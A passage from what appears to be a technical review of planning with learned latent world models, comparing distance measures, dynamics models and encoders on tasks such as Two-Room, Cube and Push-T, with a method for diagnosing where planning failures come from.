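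With perfect predictions the limit would still be 1.5, so most of the uncertainty here comes from uneven stretching. Prediction error matters more closer to the goal, where a plan with a cost of 0.1 is certain to rank ahead only of plans with costs above 0.4. With perfect predictions, that threshold would be 0.15. This is consistent with the weak correlations at the end of the search.

The condition fails in the opening example because moving the arm changes the code but not the real cost, so no value of $L$ is large enough. The planner can still rank plans correctly, but the condition no longer guarantees it. Wang and colleagues did not measure $m$, $L$ or $e$ for their encoders.

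### Changing only the distance

Retraining an encoder also changes its dynamics model, so a cleaner test freezes both and changes the distance measure the planner uses. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) does this with a reproduction of LeWorldModel on Two-Room, where an agent must pass through a doorway to reach a goal in another room.

A linear probe recovered the agent's position with an $R^2$ of 0.99. But the distance between codes stopped rising once two positions were about 80 units apart and fell beyond about 120, so moving away from the goal could bring the agent's code closer to the goal's code. Using this distance, the planner reached 13 of 50 goals that were 100 steps away. It reached 44 when it used the distance between the probe's position estimates instead, and 49 when it used a small network trained to estimate the number of steps between two frames, probably because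 the network had learned that crossing the wall takes a detour.

The learned estimate was less reliable with the original authors' weights, reaching 17 goals while the linear probe reached 35. Singh attributes this to the dynamics model, whose predicted codes differed more from the real codes that the network had mostly learned from.

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by the distance measure from errors caused by the dynamics model. Its alternative distance is the length of the shortest path through a graph that links each training frame's code to its nearest neighbors. The researchers also replaced the dynamics model with the simulator, which ran every candidate plan so that the encoder could encode the true final frame. The table gives success rates at the longest distances tested, on one set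 of 100 start-goal pairs. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube.

| Task | Code distance, learned dynamics | Code distance, simulator | Path distance, learned dynamics | Path distance, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| Push-T | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

In Two-Room, perfect dynamics did not help until the distance changed too. With both changes, the planner solved every case, so the codes had kept what the task needs. In Cube, both the distance and the dynamics were at fault. In Push-T, nearly two-thirds of attempts still failed after both changes. You et al. suggest that contact may be the difficulty. A gripper a few millimeters from a cube looks almost the same as one that has grasped it, so the encoder may give them neighboring codes, even though only the second can lift the cube.

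*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) explains how a fact can be easy to read from a code and still have little effect on the distance between codes. A direction with variance $\lambda$ contributes $2\lambda$ on average to the squared distance between two random codes. A probe can amplify a direction with a tiny variance, but in a fixed distance that direction's contribution stays small. Even if all 192 numbers in a LeWorldModel code varied equally and independently, two numbers that held the task state would supply only about 1 percent of the squared distance.

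In a control experiment, training an encoder so that a small network could recover the state from its code helped planning less consistently than training distances between codes to match distances between states.

### How far this applies to VAEs

The models above learned without reconstruction, so their success rates are weak evidence about VAEs. The argument about distance still applies to VAEs, as the linear case illustrates. With a KL weight of 1, the encoder's mean has a variance of $1 - \sigma^2/\lambda$ along each direction it keeps, where $\sigma^2$ is the decoder variance and $\lambda$ is now the direction's variance in the pixels. For $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the mean's variance is 0.9998 for the passing cloud and 0.99 for the warning light.

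The cloud and the light therefore count almost equally in the distance between two codes. This is an improvement on pixel distance, where the cloud counts 41 times as much. But if the code keeps 30 irrelevant directions along with the light, the light accounts for only about 3 percent of the squared distance.

Some direct evidence comes from *Embed to Control* (Watter, Springenberg and colleagues, 2015), which tested planning with several kinds of code on a task where an agent crosses a plane with obstacles. An ordinary VAE reconstructed the images best but never reached the goal. The paper's own model, a VAE trained together with locally linear dynamics, always reached it. Its paths had an average cost of 25.1, compared with 91.3 for the ordinary VAE and 20.2 for planning from the true state. The ordinary VAE's dynamics model, trained afterwards, also predicted badly, so poor distances between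 codes were only part of the problem.

*Hierarchical Foresight* (2019) avoids this confusion by predicting images and changing only how the planner compares them with the goal. In a maze with three levels of difficulty, the planner succeeded in 93, 68 and 33 percent of trials when it used pixel distance, and in 62, 49 and 23 percent when it used distance in a VAE's code. The code distance was close to zero whenever the agent was fairly near the goal, so the planner often stopped short. The encoder may have lost the agent's exact position or given it too little weight, and a probe could have helped to tell which.

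In *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison on object pushing and found that a learned estimate of the number of steps to the goal worked better than distance in a VAE code.

### Policies that learn their own readout

A trained policy can learn to ignore irrelevant parts of a code. In the block example, even a linear policy can multiply the first number by ten and ignore the arm. Unequal scales may slow its learning. Still, poor results with a distance-based planner are weak evidence that a learned policy would fail on the same code.

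In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018), a policy learns its own readout of a VAE code, but its reward is the negative distance between that code and the goal image's code. Even if the policy can read a block's position perfectly, it can still learn to put the arm in the right place instead of the block. In practice, this reward was good enough to train policies, whereas distances in an ordinary autoencoder's code often did not lead to meaningful behavior.

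A learned cost can also fail. Sommer and Schilling trained a network that takes two codes and estimates the number of steps to the goal. For Two-Room goals 100 steps away, using this estimate as the cost raised the cross-entropy planner's success from 13.3 to 73.0 percent with LeWorldModel, but with another world model, PLDM, success fell from 52.0 to 49.3 percent.

### Comparing the code with the state and the frames

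The most direct test of a code is to train the same downstream system three times: from the code, from the true state, and from the raw frames that the encoder receives. Suppose the system succeeds 95 percent of the time from the state, 90 percent from the frames and 60 percent from the code. Then the training method can solve the task, and the frames contain enough information to do so. The 30-point gap between frames and code must exist because the encoder lost information or stored it in a form that the system can't use well.

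If the system also scored 60 percent with the frames, the code would not be the most likely cause of the failure. The frames might lack information such as velocity, or the system might not have learned to extract it from the pixels. If the system scores higher with the code than with the frames, the code must be easier to learn from.

These conclusions depend on giving each input the same experience, number of updates and amount of tuning. A system that starts from frames also has to learn to extract visual features, so a short training run underestimates how useful the frames are. It should train until its score levels off, and it should have access to any recordings used to train the encoder. Each input needs several training runs, because scores can vary more between runs than between inputs.

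Further substitutions can narrow down why performance differs between using frames and using the code. If replacing the distance with a learned cost function closes the gap while the encoder and dynamics stay frozen, the problem was the distance. If replacing the learned dynamics with the simulator closes it while the encoder and cost function stay the same, the problem was the dynamics. If neither helps, and a larger policy with more training can't close the gap either, lost information is the most likely explanation. Rendering pairs of scenes that differ in a single fact can then show which fact is missing.

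In Cube, the two repairs together raised success from 31 to 74 percent, so at least 43 points of the shortfall did not come from lost information. The remaining 26 points could come from information the encoder discarded, from a path distance that is still wrong around contact, or from the planner's search. Running the same planner with distances between true states would test the last possibility. If it still failed in a quarter of cases, the code would not be the cause.
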